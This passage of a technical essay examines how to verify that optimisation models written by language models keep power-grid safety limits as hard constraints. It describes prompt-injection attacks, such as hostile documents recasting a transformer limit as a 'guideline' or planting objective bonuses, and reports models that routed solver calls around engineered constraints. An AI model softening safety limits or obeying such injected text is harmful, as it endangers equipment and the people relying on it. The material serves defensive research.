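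A correct optimal value is weak evidence that the limits are intact. ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained for this work, matched the reference value in 354 cases, but 110 of those outputs (31.1%) still contained an error. MiniMax-M2.5 matched it in 388 cases, and 4 of those outputs contained an error. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) deleted constraints one at a time from correct models, and 42% of the 846 deletions left the optimal value unchanged. This happens when the deleted constraint wasn't restricting the solution. For example, deleting the transformer's 100 MW limit doesn't change the optimal value on a day when its owner loses money on every megawatt.

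Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, score the parts of a model separately. In one aircraft-assignment problem, the generated model reached the reference optimum exactly, although it had only the availability and demand constraints and lacked the capacity limit and the requirement that the variables be 0 or 1. They also compare the numerical values of generated and reference constraints at the same inputs, which can reveal a wrong coefficient in a constraint that looks right. In their tests of three language models, solution quality depended mainly on these numerical errors and on how many of the true constraints were present. An average score is not enough for safety limits, because a model with 19 of 20 constraints may be missing the one for the transformer.

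*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) reports that agents put cost ahead of feasibility simply because the prompt listed cost first. The paper proposes adding engineering experience to the documents the agents retrieve. That should help with unintentional mistakes, but an attacker may also be able to write to those documents.

### Can software recover a limit that is missing?

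*Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports that language models can find errors in solver code but can hardly find them in the optimisation model itself. In one case, a language model overlooked the constraints that make flow into each point of a network equal flow out. It found them when the researchers prompted it to name the standard problem class, maximum flow. This works for constraints that textbooks attach to a type of problem, but naming the class would not reveal a rating that one operator has chosen for one transformer.

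Another approach is to learn from users' corrections to bad schedules. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model that proposes missing rules with a solver that fits and tests them. It repaired 30 of 38 faulty models, compared with 23 for the best alternative.

They illustrate the difficulty with a manufacturer that makes x motors and y machines, each of which needs one motor. The model omits that dependency:

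maximise 2x + 5y, subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4, with x and y non-negative whole numbers

The solver proposes three machines and no motors. The user changes this to two of each, which is the best plan under the missing constraint x ≥ y. But the constraint y ≤ 2 would explain the correction equally well, and so would changing the objective to 3x + 4y. If software responded to an engineer's correction of a 150 MW schedule by changing the objective, it would lower the price of power and leave the transformer without a limit. Learning from corrections also requires someone to notice the bad schedules.

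Language models can also review finished optimisation models. The *OptArgus* detector uses separate agents for the objective, variables, constraints and code. It raised no alarm on 85.3% of correct models, compared with 48.3% for a single agent. When the researchers planted one error in each of 1,266 models, OptArgus identified the exact error type in its first finding in 40.3% of cases. On the 6,292 natural outputs, its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are right, was 0.617 out of 1. Li and Hai got better results from a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, on a smaller test. Using a majority vote over five answers, it caught 93.2% of altered models and wrongly flagged 11.7% of correct ones.

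These reviewers help catch honest mistakes, but they are vulnerable to an attacker in the same way as the language model they review, because they read the same problem description. A document that calls the transformer's limit a planning guideline could mislead both the model and its reviewers.

### Keep the limits in separate code and add them last

Engineers know their safety limits in advance, so checking for them is much easier than judging a whole model. Li and Hai found that a trusted reference model helps a lot. One of their tests cuts a capacity to zero. If the reference model then has no solution but the generated model still has one, the generated model isn't enforcing that capacity. Their tests caught all 270 constraint deletions for which the reference guaranteed this kind of outcome. Without a reference, they caught none of the 846 deletions, because a model with a deleted constraint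 is still consistent with itself.

The language model should therefore supply its part of the formulation as data, not as a program that runs the solver. In the system of Hu and colleagues, the language model produces typed variables, objective terms and constraints in a fixed structure. Li and Hai use a similar format in which coefficients refer to numbers by identifier, and ordinary code looks up the numbers and rejects unknown identifiers. For the transformer, trusted code would load this data, add x ≤ 100 as a new constraint, call the solver and read the answer. Generated code cannot delete or overwrite the limit if none of it runs after the limit is added.

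Trusted code also has to call the solver. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, found that language models would wrap the call so that hard cases went to search loops they had written themselves. The researchers had to forbid this in the prompt. Such a loop wouldn't contain the constraints that engineers had added to the solver's model.

*LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026) uses a language model to help divide power among radio channels, but the model supplies only a weight for each channel. Fixed code clips negative weights to zero, scales the rest to sum to 1 and keeps total power within its limit, whatever weights the model supplies. If the language model fails, the controller keeps using the last valid settings.

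This separation doesn't help with a limit the engineers forgot to list or entered wrongly.

### Compare the final model with the trusted list

The remaining checks examine the finished model or its solution. The table shows their results for the transformer at the true price of 40. The middle column gives results for a penalty that engineers wrote in trusted code, and the last column for one that the language model wrote as part of the extracted objective. Both penalties have a weight of 500.

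| Check | Hard constraint | Penalty in trusted code | Penalty in the extracted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the trusted list | Match | No match | No match |
| Maximise the load | 100 MW | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Fix the load at 120 MW | No solution | Solution | Solution |
| Multiply the extracted objective by 1,000 | 100 MW | 150 MW | 100 MW |
| Recheck the returned solution | 100 MW, accepted | 100 MW, accepted | 100 MW, accepted |

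The comparison should use the model loaded in the solver, because a written formulation can contain a constraint that the code never adds. *OptArgus* includes this as an error type. For each limit, ordinary code compares the variables, coefficients, direction and right-hand side with the trusted entry.

A softened limit can look much like the hard limit it replaces. Instead of x ≤ 100, the model may contain x − s ≤ 100, with s ≥ 0 and a penalty on s in the objective. A search for a constraint named "transformer limit" with the number 100 would still find a match, so the check has to compare the whole constraint with x ≤ 100 to detect the extra −s.

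Exact comparison can raise false alarms, since 0.01x ≤ 1 is the same limit as x ≤ 100 but is written differently. This isn't a problem for constraints that trusted code has just added, because their form is already known. More seriously, the comparison checks only how a constraint is written, so the model could contain x ≤ 100 exactly as listed while a different variable controls the equipment.

### Maximise the violation

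For each limit, trusted code can replace the whole objective, including any penalties, with the amount by which the limit is violated, and maximise that under the same constraints. For the transformer, it maximises x − 100. If the limit is a hard constraint, the maximum is 0, at 100 MW. If the limit is only a penalty, it is removed with the objective, and the maximum is 50, at 150 MW.

A pass covers every possible objective at once, apart from the numerical tolerances. That makes this the strongest of the checks, but several details can spoil it:

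- The solver must prove an upper bound. If it stops early with a best load of 90 MW and a bound of 130 MW, the test has not settled anything.
- An infeasible model has no maximum. Software that treats "no solution" as "no violation" would pass it.
- The test should maximise the physical quantity. In the earlier example with a second outgoing line, maximising x alone gives 100 MW, but maximising the sum of both loads gives 150 MW.
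- The tested model must be the one the solver then uses. If a language model regenerates the code afterwards, the result no longer applies.

Constraints extracted from text can also keep the test from detecting a missing limit. If a document adds x ≤ 80, the maximum is 80 MW whether or not the model contains the 100 MW limit, and the omission shows up only when that document changes. Li and Hai prove the related result that tests of this general kind can't detect extra constraints that never bind at any point the tests visit. The engineers can avoid the problem by leaving out the extracted constraints during the test. Removing constraints can only enlarge the feasible set, so a pass still applies to the full model.

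The check requires one solve for each limit. For models with whole-number variables, it is often enough to let those variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easier to solve. This enlarges the feasible set, so if the maximum is still 100 MW, the original model cannot exceed 100 MW either. If the maximum is higher, the engineers have to solve the original version to find out whether the limit holds.

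Engineers need to adjust the test for other encodings. With a strict priority order, they should run it after trusted code has fixed the excess at its smallest possible value, so in the earlier emergency the test would give 120 MW. With an action filter, the planner's model allows 150 MW by design, so they have to test the filter instead.

A quicker but weaker check is to try known points in the model. Gurobi's *Testing*, a guide to checking models that language models have written, suggests setting every variable to zero or entering a plan already in use. To test a safety limit, the point should violate it. If the engineers fix x at 120 MW, a model with the hard constraint has no solution, while either penalty version has one. This tests only one load, so it would miss a limit wrongly entered as 110 MW.

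Changing the limit and watching the optimal value is an unreliable check. Li and Hai reimplemented a tester that cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags the model if the optimal value moves by less than 5%. It flagged 54.9% of correct models, largely because many real capacities have room to spare. It would also miss a limit that had been replaced by a penalty. If the transformer's limit drops from 100 to 0.1 MW, the solver returns 0.1 MW and the optimal value falls from 4,000 to 4, whether the model uses the hard constraint or a penalty of 500.

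### Multiply the extracted objective by 1,000

The rescaling test multiplies every term the language model wrote in the objective by 1,000, leaves the trusted terms unchanged and solves the problem again. The transformer's price becomes 40,000. The solver still returns 100 MW with the hard constraint, but it returns 150 MW with a trusted penalty of 500.

One extra solve tests all the limits together, so the test is a quick way to find penalties that engineers have forgotten. It also shows roughly how large a factor a deliberate penalty can withstand. For example, the weight of 500 holds at a factor of 10 but fails at 20.

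The software should check the new solution against each limit instead of comparing whole schedules. If several schedules are equally good, the solver may return a different one the second time even when all the limits are hard, and comparing schedules would then raise a false alarm.

The test misses a penalty that the language model wrote inside the extracted objective, because the multiplication scales the penalty too. The solver then maximises 40,000x − 500,000 · max(0, x − 100) and returns 100 MW, as before. Li and Hai's own tests have the same limitation and detected none of the changes when they doubled the objectives of 326 models. They call this harmless because the best decisions stay the same, but here the unchanged decision hides the error that *OptArgus* describes.

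A trusted penalty can also pass this test if its weight is large enough. At the true price, any weight above 40,000 still enforces the limit after rescaling by a factor of 1,000, but an attacker could write a coefficient large enough to outweigh it. If the price that day is −20, the load is 0 MW both before and after rescaling. An overload in the second solve therefore shows that the limit isn't hard, but the absence of an overload is very weak evidence that it is.

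### Recheck the solution with separate code

The last check calculates the transformer's load from the commands about to be sent to the equipment and compares it with 100 MW. This is the same test the penalty loop uses for acceptance, and it can catch failures that the other checks miss, such as code that reads the wrong variable or accepts an unfinished solve.

Wang and colleagues measured how often returned answers passed an independent check. Three language models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote solvers for 100 problems with 4,577 sets of data. When the models wrote their own search algorithm, 61% to 86% of answers passed, depending on the model. When they used a Python interface to an established solver, 84% to 89% passed. For problems with an objective, the check tested optimality as well as feasibility, so some rejected answers may have been feasible but suboptimal.

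DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate with the Python interface fell from 84% to 68% when the prompt also suggested ways to make the search efficient. The researchers traced such failures partly to bounds that the language model had added without checking them.

Gurobi's guide suggests asking the language model to help write the code that checks feasibility, and mentions an open-source solution checker. Generated code is reasonable for finding accidental mistakes. When an attack is possible, engineers should write this code themselves, because a language model that has read an attacker's false limit of 150 MW may write the same number into the check.

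Some limits have to be checked by simulation. In a power grid, opening one line can overload another, and comparing single commands won't reveal this. In Rafy, software predicts the state of the network after each proposed action and rejects the action if it would exceed a line rating, disconnect part of the network or shed too much load.

A recheck examines one solution at a time, so it can miss that a limit is soft. With a penalty of 500, the transformer's schedule passes every day that the price is 40, and the operator gets no warning. On the day of the attack, the recheck blocks the 150 MW schedule, and the operator needs a fallback. The recheck also can't detect false measurements or equipment data.

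### Has anyone compared the encodings under attack?

No published experiment appears to have injected terms into an extracted objective and then compared a penalty, a hard constraint, a priority order and a filter. The comparison is therefore based on the mathematics and on similar experiments.

Rafy's work studies the most similar threat. It models four kinds of injection against an agent that controls a power grid: an open instruction to ignore the rules, a disguised instruction, a false procedure in a retrieved document and a false claim of authority. But the agent proposes commands, such as changing a generator's output, so no optimisation objective is involved. The RoboGuard tests also used hostile requests, but they targeted a robot's plans.

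*Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) comes closer to comparing designs, though without an attacker. It simulates a market in which households trade electricity while a language model sets policy. Ordinary code calculates the resulting voltages and line loads. If any would be out of range, the code scales all the trades down by a common factor until every value is within range, which guarantees zero violations in the simulation. A second version, in which the language model controls the market directly without this step, does produce violations.

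An experiment on the solver would add little, because once the objective is known, the mathematics determines whether 600x outweighs a penalty of 500. It is not yet known how often language models given hostile text put a planted bonus into the objective, or how often a sentence about "guidelines" in that text leads them to soften a limit they would otherwise have written as a constraint. The 484 expert-checked problems behind *OptArgus* would be a good starting point for testing this, since each already has a correct optimisation model to compare with.
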